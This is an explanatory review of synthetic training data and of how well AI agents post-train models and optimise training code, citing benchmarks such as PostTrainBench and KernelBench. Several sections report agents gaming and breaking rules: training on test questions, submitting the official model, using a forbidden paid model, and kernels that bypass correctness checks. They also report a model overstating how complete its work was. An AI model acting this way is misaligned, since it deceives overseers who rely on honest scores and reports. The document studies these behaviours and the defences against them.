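| Training tasks | Origin | Tasks available | Repositories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 22.0% |
| SWE-Gym | Developers' real changes | 2,400 | 11 | 54.8% |
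| SWE-smith | Mostly machine-made bugs | 50,000 | 128 | 54.6% |
| Scale-SWE | Real changes, with tests and descriptions by agents | 100,000 | 5,200 | 64.0% |

The table only partly supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that real data are inherently more effective than large amounts of synthetic data. The results for SWE-Gym and SWE-smith differ by one task out of 500, although SWE-smith had about 20 times as many tasks to draw on, which suggests that a real task improves a model more than a machine-made one. But the best result came from their own dataset, Scale-SWE, which also has far more variety than either and isn't purely human. Developers wrote the code changes, while agents set up the software, wrote tests and described the problems. Four doctoral students checked 100 of these tasks and found 94 valid.

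The real changes supplied a wider range of bugs. When a model sorted the bugs into ten types, most of SWE-smith's were logic errors. Scale-SWE's were spread more evenly across the types and included mismatches between parts of a program that tend to appear only in large projects.

### Problems that a model sets itself

Without a teacher, the same model has to produce both the problems and the solutions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with short programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part missing for the model to work out. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs.

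For the first two types, the model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The answer is therefore right even if the model couldn't have worked it out. Python also runs each program twice and discards any that give different results. The model learns by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It earns a reward for solving problems and another for setting useful ones. If s̄ is the average success rate on a problem over several attempts, the reward for setting it is

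$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1, \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A problem scores 0 if the model solves it every time or never, and 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts.

The researchers report that their best model beat the previous best by 1.8 points on the average of coding and mathematics tests, without any human-curated problems. But those two models had different starting points. Grouping the results by starting model gives a less tidy picture:

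| Starting model | Before training | Self-made problems | Human-curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 46.3 and 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 41.5 to 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

For the Coder model, which had extra training on code before the experiment, self-made problems gave clearly better results than human-curated ones. For the other two models, the results were close, with the best human-curated set slightly ahead. One more correct answer on a 30-question mathematics contest adds about 0.3 points to the average, so gaps of one or two points are small. Other teams trained the human-data models using their own methods, so the origin of the problems isn't the only difference between the models.

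Most of the benefit came from practising on the problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain Qwen model only to solve problems and not to write better ones, it still reached 45.4. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since all the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, from software engineering. One model learned both to plant bugs in real repositories and to fix them. A second model trained with the same settings and software environments, but on human-written or human-curated bug reports and tests. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Simply prompting a model for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, so the method also had to make the bugs harder, partly by reusing the model's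 failed repairs. In SWE-smith, too, bugs produced by prompting a model were the least useful.

A stronger model can still improve self-play. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a teacher attempts the same planted bugs as the student, and the bug-planting model learns to favour bugs that let the student learn something from the teacher. This system reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, 2.8 points above self-play with the student alone. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model receives a summary of its failures after each training stage and proposes new settings for the program that generates its next training problems.

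### Notes that a model writes for its own training

A model can also learn to write better training data by testing which of its examples improve it most. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a passage of text and prompted it to list the passage's implications. They trained the model on the passage and these notes, then tested it with questions without showing it the passage again. In each of two rounds, the system, called SEAL, tried five sets of notes for each of 50 passages and trained the model to write notes more like the set that helped most.

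| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and Qwen's notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and Qwen's notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage at a time, the small model's notes caught up with those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but their 0.7-point lead is too small to count as a win. With 200 passages, the lead was 4.4 points over 974 questions, which is about the margin of error if the two scores are independent. Unlike the small model, GPT-4.1 had no chance to learn from the scores its notes produced. The experiment shows that feedback can make up for using a weaker model to write the notes. It included no human-written notes, so it doesn't compare either model with a person.

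This kind of feedback requires a lot of computation. SEAL has to train and test the model to score each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

Zweiger and colleagues did include a human baseline in another test, where a model chose how to transform a few example puzzles and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts on eight held-out puzzles, up from 20% before SEAL. A human-designed recipe scored 100%, partly because the researchers had kept only puzzles that the best settings could solve.

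### What the same money buys

The main attraction of synthetic data is its price, which comparisons of equal numbers of examples ignore. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares equal budgets. It uses preference data, where each example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. It estimates that a human-labelled example costs $1.30. For the synthetic examples, a model with 8 billion weights wrote the prompts and answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which answer was better. These cost about 1 cent each for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

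The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights, first to imitate the better answers and then to prefer them to the worse ones. They used another language model to measure the win rate, the share of cases in which it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human source. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, then scores levelled off or fell. The helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo-3-7B, dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

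Human data needed a much larger budget than synthetic data. On helpfulness, spending up to $1,000 on HelpSteer3, the best human source, made little difference. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, it passed the best synthetic score for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, human data scored below synthetic data for all three models even at $13,000. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% with no training to 20% with 230 human examples, and reached only 53% with 12,000.

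Quantity only partly explains the advantage of synthetic data. On summarization, Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with 10,000 human examples. Its score with synthetic data fell between the $300 and $1,000 budgets, so it peaked at $300 or less. That budget bought at most about 15,500 examples, roughly 1.5 times the size of the human set.

Part of the explanation may be that the model that wrote the synthetic answers had already been through some post-training, so the base models were learning from a more capable assistant. On the human side of the comparison, people working on HelpSteer3 compared answers from AI assistants, so they mainly contributed judgement rather than writing. A language model scored the results and could have favoured text that resembles its own, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

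The estimated price of human-written data matters less, because Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they recalculated the results for prices between $1.00 and $1.60. The ceiling for synthetic data could well be different if a model stronger than one with 8 billion weights wrote it, but they didn't test this.

Other studies also find that the gains from synthetic data level off as more is added. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that synthetic and human examples were equally useful for classifying text in several languages, up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, additional human examples kept improving the model, while the gains from synthetic ones began to level off. This may be because the researchers did nothing to encourage variety in the synthetic examples. In *HSS-Synth* (2026), a study of synthetic data for the humanities and social sciences, knowledge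 skills stopped improving after about 10% of the data and instruction following after about 33%.

Adding synthetic examples can help a team that has few human ones, even if a team that can afford thousands gains nothing from mixing the two. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), training on a small human dataset plus model-written comments worked almost as well as training on a full human dataset for recognising emotions in social media posts. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data in several ways, and no mixture had a higher average score than the better source alone.

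### Does training on model output lead to collapse?

A common worry is that models will get worse as more of their training data come from other models. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their two stages, in which a model first loses the rare content in its data and later produces only a narrow range of outputs that no longer resembles the original data.

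A small calculation shows how rare content disappears. Suppose one text in 100 is about an unusual subject, and a model learns to write about it exactly 1% of the time. If the model then writes 100 new texts, the chance that none of them covers the subject is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

If the next model trains only on those texts, it may never see the subject, and neither will any later model.

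Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this depends on discarding the original data. If each generation of models adds its output to a pool that still holds the real data, the unusual text stays available. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the real data limited the damage, and calls collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. Real data still becomes a smaller share of the pool. In a *ForTIFAI* (2025) experiment modelled on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' design, that share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages.

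*Context Collapse* also reports a later proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. This seems to contradict the finding that accumulation works, but researchers define "collapse" differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could stay stable for many generations and still count as collapsed.

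That stricter definition is closer to the question of whether synthetic data can replace human data, but it ignores cost, and $1,000 buys different amounts of each. The basic collapse scenario also has no checker, so each model's errors pass to the next. In Absolute Zero, Python supplies or checks the answers, which stops most wrong ones from being rewarded. But even a perfect checker can't bring back a subject that the model has stopped writing about, so keeping real data is still useful.

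### Tasks without a reliable checker

Running a program shows whether it gives the right output, but no equivalent test exists for a helpful reply, a good summary or the emotion in a comment. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, the two human annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of summarization ones. The model that judged the final answers agreed with each annotator between 66% and 78% of the time. The model that labelled the training data was consistent, with about 90% of its 32 votes on the same side, but its labels could still be wrong.

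Human judgement defines a good answer on these tasks, so a model's label is an estimate of what people would say. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* warns that synthetic labels may miss nuances, particularly on subjective tasks. However, data from people aren't automatically better. One of Banerjee and colleagues' human sources, SHP, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which also reflect humour and how many people saw the comment. In all three cases, models trained on SHP performed worse than before training. Neither restricting the topics nor filtering by score closed the gap with HelpSteer3, whose annotators had followed written guidelines.

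For some tasks, researchers can build a checker by inventing the world the questions are about. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in fictional worlds generated entirely from rules, so a logic program can check every answer exactly. Most of the model-written alternatives it lists use another model as the judge. Environments generated from rules alone were enough to train capable search agents, though human-curated ones had richer language and better covered the tasks the agents would face.

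People also supply much of the material that automatic checks depend on. SWE-smith relies on tests written by developers to detect bugs, and SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write those questions while it still has the passage in its context. This would let the method work on any text, but a model that misread the passage could write questions that reward the same misreading.

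## Can AI agents train a model as well as human engineers do?

AI agents don't yet train small models as well overall as company engineers do, but the gap is shrinking. On PostTrainBench, the main test of this, the best agent scored 23.2% in March 2026, and a newer one has since scored 36.2%. The companies' official models score 51.1%. On function calling, where a model writes commands for software tools and must get them right, newer agents match or beat the official models. No study has given human engineers the same task under the same limits, so the official models are only a rough guide to what people could do.

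### The task

In most of the experiments on synthetic data, researchers set up and ran the training themselves. *POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the whole job of post-training to an AI agent. The agent receives one base model and has to improve its score on one test. It has 10 hours, a single H100 (a graphics processor widely used for AI) and open internet access. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings, so it has to write the training code and find or make the data itself. It can run the test's scoring script at any time.

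The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The agent trains a separate model for each combination of base model and test, so with seven tests there are 28 jobs. It may not train on the test's questions or answers or change the scoring script. It also may not start from any other model, which prevents it from downloading the official version and submitting that.

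In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove exercises that overlapped with the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and added a missing configuration file that had stopped the model from loading, and the model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, after 9 hours and 20 minutes and $4.62 in model fees.

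### How the score works

Rank and colleagues average each test's results over the four base models and then combine the seven tests. If b_i is the base models' average on test i and o_i is the official models' average, the weight of the test is

$$w_i = \frac{1/(o_i-b_i)}{\sum_j 1/(o_j-b_j)}.$$

A test on which official post-training added 28 points therefore counts three times as much as one on which it added 84. These weights also give the total a simple meaning. If s_i is the agent's result on test i, and S, B and O are the weighted averages for the agent, the base models and the official models, then

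$$\frac{S-B}{O-B} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{s_i-b_i}{o_i-b_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the gap that the agent closed, averaged equally over the seven tests. The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 36% of the gap.

| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models shown examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
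| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 22.7% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.5% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (health advice) | 18.4% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 10.6% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 9.4% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 9.0% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
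| BFCL (function calling) | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a small lead over the next two agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6%) and GPT-5.2 (21.4%). The standard deviation across each agent's three runs was between 1.1 and 2.4 points.

### Much of the early gain was format

Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, even when they have the knowledge. They averaged 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 raised their average to 25.5%, so much of that gain may just be learning to give a valid answer.

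As a useful control, Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts without training them, and the average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. The models that Claude Opus 4.6 trained averaged only 5.1 points higher than that. Function calling alone contributed 5.5 points to the difference, so on the other six tests combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained models shown examples. They scored lower on four of those six.

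Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, since correct formatting and instruction following are enough. They think matching the official models will probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model. The agents they tested rarely tried these. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. Many agents stopped early, some after two or three hours.

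### Where agents beat the official models

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent's model beat the official one:

- Gemma-3-4B on function calling (89% against 67%)
- SmolLM3-3B on function calling (91% against 84%)
- Gemma-3-4B on GPQA (33% against 31%)

The GPQA lead is fewer than ten questions out of 448, so it could be chance. The function-calling leads are larger, but they come from successful runs picked from many. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the Gemma model that reached 89%, but all its runs averaged only 30.8% on function calling, partly because of penalties for breaking the rules.

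### Two unequal sides

The companies had far more resources than the agent. Official post-training can take thousands of GPU hours, while the agent had ten. The companies' specialists can also train on far more data and revise the model many times. Given these differences, an agent that comes anywhere near the official score has done well.

But the agents had a much narrower job. An official model has to chat, write code, reason, handle several languages and behave safely, whereas each model trained by an agent only has to do well on one test. The benchmark therefore compares 28 specialist models with four general ones. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the average score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That's a reasonable description of the agent's ability, since it has to handle many kinds of job, but a high average doesn't mean that any of the resulting models is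 broadly capable. Rank and colleagues didn't test whether the model trained for function calling could still do anything else.

Agents could also score versions of their model on the test itself and submit the best one. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the chosen version may have scored highest by luck.

A fair comparison would give human engineers the same base model, target, chip and 10 hours as the agents. The engineers might also do well on function calling, since the official models weren't built for that one test. Without that comparison, an agent's win over an official model shows that narrow training can beat general training, which would probably be true whether agents or engineers did the training.

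### Runs that broke the rules

After each run, a second AI agent, Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code and checked for forbidden data or models. Any run it flagged received the base model's score. It flagged 23 violations by five of the agents that Rank and colleagues added later. Most involved training on test questions, either directly or after copying them into supposedly synthetic data. Some agents instead wrote training examples around the particular questions their model had failed. One submitted the official model after its own training attempts failed. In a separate case, an agent noted that using a paid model to generate data was forbidden, then did it anyway hours later.

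Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged for cheating 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall, was never flagged.

The penalties make the scores harder to interpret, because a low score can reflect broken rules rather than poor training. Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged eight times across its 12 HumanEval runs. If each flag was for a different run, only four runs kept their real scores, and those four must have averaged about 40% or more to produce the published 24.7%. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can also miss violations or flag honest runs.

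### Scores since March

*TrainExplorer* (2026) lists newer results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.6%, Kimi K3 32.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 32.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had scored 9.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of the gap between the base and official models, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The four base models have very different official scores, so a result on one of them can't be compared with a full average. The table shows weighted scores for each model, and the last row is the full PostTrainBench score.

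| Base model | No training | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Official model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.7% | 34.9% | 49.4% | 14.6 pp |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.3% | 41.2% | 63.8% | 22.6 pp |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% | 8.3 pp |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.6% | 32.4% | 46.6% | 14.2 pp |
| All four | 7.5% | 36.2% | 51.1% | 14.9 pp |

The SmolLM3-3B result alone makes the agent look much closer to the official models than it is on average. The gap on Qwen3-4B is almost three times as large.

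On function calling, the models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4%, compared with 85.0% for the official models. They clearly beat the official Gemma and SmolLM3 models and scored within a point of the two official Qwen models. Agent-trained models also beat official ones in a few other individual comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's Qwen3-4B scored 82.6% on HumanEval, against 77.4% for the official model, and Kimi K3's SmolLM3-3B scored 34.9% on health advice, against 29.6%. Agents remain far behind in other areas. GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 26.4% on creative writing and 7.5% on contest mathematics, compared with 70.2% and 29.2% for the official models.

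### What guidance adds, and who wrote it

Three research teams gave agents more structure than a command line and a goal. People designed each structure or supplied the knowledge in it, so the gains didn't come from AI alone.

| System | Agent's model | Base models | Plain agent | With guidance | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | All four | 23.2 | 26.9 | 51.1 |
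| AutoTrainess | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All four | 12.1 | 19.6 | 51.1 |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | All four | 31.7 | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| RSI-Master | Kimi K3 | Qwen3-4B only | 43.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 |

The RSI-Master row uses an unweighted average, a 12-hour limit and different test settings, so its scores are not comparable with those in the other rows.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned human experience of training models into written workflows and rules for an agent, which is close to giving it a set of human-written skills. The agent has to check what answer format the test requires, try a small training run before a full one, look at 15 random outputs after each evaluation and log every experiment. It also has to use a specified training program rather than write its own.

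The rules raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.7 points, but that gain is uncertain because differences between set-ups can be almost as large. Rank and colleagues measured plain GPT-5.4 in the same harness at 20.2%, three points below the baseline that Yu and colleagues measured on a different chip. On Gemma-3-4B, the rules lowered the score by a point. The larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started much lower, is more convincing.

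Giving an agent only part of the guidance could be worse than giving it none. On Qwen3-4B, the plain agent scored 26.7% and the full system scored 32.6%. The score fell to 20.2% when Yu and colleagues removed only the training rules, and to about 24% when they removed either the evaluation rules or the logging and planning rules. The parts may depend on one another, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs.

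TrainExplorer instead gives the agent a library of training methods that its developers compiled from more than 300 research papers. A planning agent picks methods that suit the task. Other agents then propose an experiment, run it and review the result, changing only one part of the training process at a time so they can tell what caused any improvement. From one run to the next, the system switched to a new training method or data source 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a plain agent.

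With the same model, TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than plain Claude Code. Much of the benefit seems to depend on knowledge from published research. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8% and plain Claude Code scored 33.0%. Without the planning stage that draws on the library, TrainExplorer scored 32.5%, so the cycle of experiment and review added nothing by itself in that test.

Function calling accounts for 3.3 of the 7.3 points. Plain Claude Code averaged 94% on function calling with Qwen3-1.7B but 31% to 35% with the other three base models. One successful run and two at the base model's score would give exactly those low averages, so the plain agent may have failed or broken the rules in two out of three runs on those models. *TrainExplorer* describes no check for violations in the new system's runs. If there wasn't one, the comparison penalised violations only in the plain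 agent's runs.

### A tool layer that limits cheating

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent violations by limiting what an agent can do. Its tool layer, Experiment OS, gives agents fixed operations for adding data, training and evaluating, and records how each model was produced. A main agent assigns research directions to several worker agents, and AI reviewers check the workers' conclusions against the records. People built the tools and defined the roles, while the agents choose the experiments.

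Adding only the tool layer to Claude Code raised its average on Qwen3-4B from 43.7 to 51.3 and cut the share of experiments with a violation from 8.2% to 4.7%. In Codex, violations fell from 32.9% to 10.5%, but the score barely changed (43.3 to 43.5). The full system scored 54.5 with no recorded violations, compared with 46.5 for the best agent system without Du and colleagues' tools. Codex with GPT-6 looked for violations, and human experts rechecked every one it found. Their review would correct false alarms but not catch violations that Codex missed.

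Du and colleagues also ran AutoTrainess with Kimi K3, and it scored 30.8, well below plain Claude Code and Codex with the same model. As a rival team, they may not have set it up as well as its developers would. The rules that helped GPT-5.4 could also lower the score of a stronger model, just as some curated skills lower scores by replacing an approach the model already handles well.

Du and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the function-calling gains. In their version of that test, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 64.0 and the official model 63.0. On PostTrainBench, the same two models scored 0% and 95%. Du and colleagues may have used different questions as well as different settings, but a difference this large suggests that part of what agents teach models on PostTrainBench is the format its scoring script requires.

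RSI-Master also did well on narrow targets outside PostTrainBench. Du and colleagues used it to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each of 13 other tests, and the copies beat the official model on seven of them. On law exam questions, for example, the copy scored 32.2% and the official model 16.1%. Using eight chips and a larger base model with 35 billion weights, RSI-Master produced a model that beat the official version by seven problems out of 182 on one programming test but trailed it in contest mathematics (73.3% against 83.3%).

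In another run, a human expert read the experiment records partway through and advised the main agent on what to try next. The best AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3% to 26.7%, a gain of one correct answer on the 30-question test, while the run without advice stayed at 23.3%.

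## Can AI-written training code and research methods beat those of human researchers?

AI agents can now speed up a piece of training code far more than a skilled person does in a working day, as long as a program can time the code and check its output. They have also found better fixes for specific faults in small models than experienced researchers proposed on their first try. They did much worse on two open research questions that no program could score, and the researchers who set those questions rejected both of the agents' papers. Most of the favourable results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

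### Faster code for training a small model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company ran on every model it released. The model was given code that trains a small language model and had to speed it up as much as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrote the code, ran it, timed it and tried again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

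According to Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on their abilities and risks, the code trains the language model on an ordinary processor rather than the graphics chips that companies use for real training. The human standard is an expert's reference solution, which runs 4 times as fast as the starting code. Claude Opus 4's best speed-up averaged 2.993 times and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 1.875 times, though both models exceeded a 4-times speed-up in their best runs.

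The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is. If the original takes 100 minutes, a version 52 times as fast takes just under 2 minutes. If an engineer had already cut the original to 25 minutes, the same final version would be only 13 times as fast. On another test in the same system card, Claude Opus 4 made code run 72.65 times as fast in its best run and still missed the target for the hardest version of the test. Anthropic therefore warns readers not to focus on the multiple or treat it as a gain in real training. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person working on the same code, more informative.

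Even that comparison doesn't involve equal effort. The human figure is what one person reaches in four to eight hours. *When AI builds itself* gives no result for a person working for a week, and no running time or computing cost for Mythos Preview. Extra hours probably don't explain the whole gap between 4 and 52, but the published figures don't show how much of it they explain.

The test has since become much less useful for telling models apart from people. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it no longer runs its automated tests of AI research because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. Anthropic still judged that the new model was not close to replacing its researchers. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and it exaggerated how complete its work was.

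### What people supply to AlphaEvolve

A faster version of Anthropic's test code has little use outside the test. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has worked on more practical code. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler output and kernels for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. Matrix multiplication is the main calculation in training a language model, so a faster kernel for it can make real training runs cheaper.

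AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs for the same problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user usually supplies the evaluator. The user also has to describe the problem and provide a starting program, which is typically simple and unoptimised.

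Choosing the right goal can take longer than writing the code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Although AlphaEvolve wrote the winning programs, crediting the whole result to AI leaves out the experts' work.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun gives a better human standard than a single expert's solution, because many people have competed in it. Contestants try to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time, and they publish their code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the records into tasks. An AI agent gets the previous record's code and has to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with a hint that ranges from pseudocode (an outline of the program) to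 a paper-style description. In mid-2025, agents often couldn't implement a known improvement even with detailed hints, let alone find a new one.

Newer agents have done much better. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and rents out computing power, uses a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants can change the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights at each step), the starting weights and some settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip hours over two weeks.

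That lead had ended by August, when the best human entry claimed 2,600 steps. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents had to start from an older version of the code that needed 3,290 steps, and they had no internet access. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than eight days on a machine with eight H200 chips. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

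| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Much of Fable 5's lead came from working longer. After 24 hours, it had reached 3,010 steps and Opus 5 had reached 3,045. That 35-step gap is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same model at that stage, which is about 54 steps. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one.

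The human record is just as hard to interpret, because it came from a community whose members can build on one another's code, and some of them may use AI tools. One person working for eight days without internet access would probably not reach 2,600 steps either. Prime Intellect also reports a less favourable result from another company, Intology. In about 2.7 days, Intology's agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

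None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or treated a crash they had caused as proof that it didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its code. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Opus 5 retested a setting after the rest of its code had changed and set a new record. This suggests that patience and good statistics account for much of the progress in the contest.

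### When the test itself is faulty

A speed-up counts only if the faster code still gives the right answer. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user looked at some of the kernels and found they were bogus. A fault in how the test handled memory had let them bypass the correctness check.

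Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised benchmark for this kind of code, explains how a kernel can pass without doing any work. The test calculates the right answer with standard code and leaves it in memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the result from the same place. If the kernel does nothing, the old answer is still there, and the test records a correct result in almost no time. Other kernels it lists call the standard code they were supposed to replace.

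Sakana apologised and promised to revise its paper. Its statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, adds that the system could also exploit other weaknesses in the tasks. Sakana made its test harder to exploit, and Stanford strengthened its own tests and published a guide to judging whether a claimed speed-up makes sense.

An invented example shows how a plausibility check can work. An operation has to move 6 gigabytes of data, and the chip can move 3 gigabytes per millisecond. No kernel can finish in less than 2 milliseconds. If the standard version takes 3 milliseconds, the largest possible speed-up is

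$$\frac{3}{6/3} = 1.5,$$

so a result of 50 times must be an error.

Ordinary correctness tests miss many such cases. In the General Software Optimization benchmark, agents try to match an expert's speed-up of real software. Up to 30% of a model's attempts cheated in ways the tests didn't detect, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. The benchmark's developers now use a second program to look for cheating in the code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* instead uses held-out tasks, which can reveal code that improves the visible score without improving real performance.

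Prime Intellect also protects its speedrun against lucky results. To claim a record, an agent must train the model eight times with fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The average result must beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

### Research methods for fixing faults in a model

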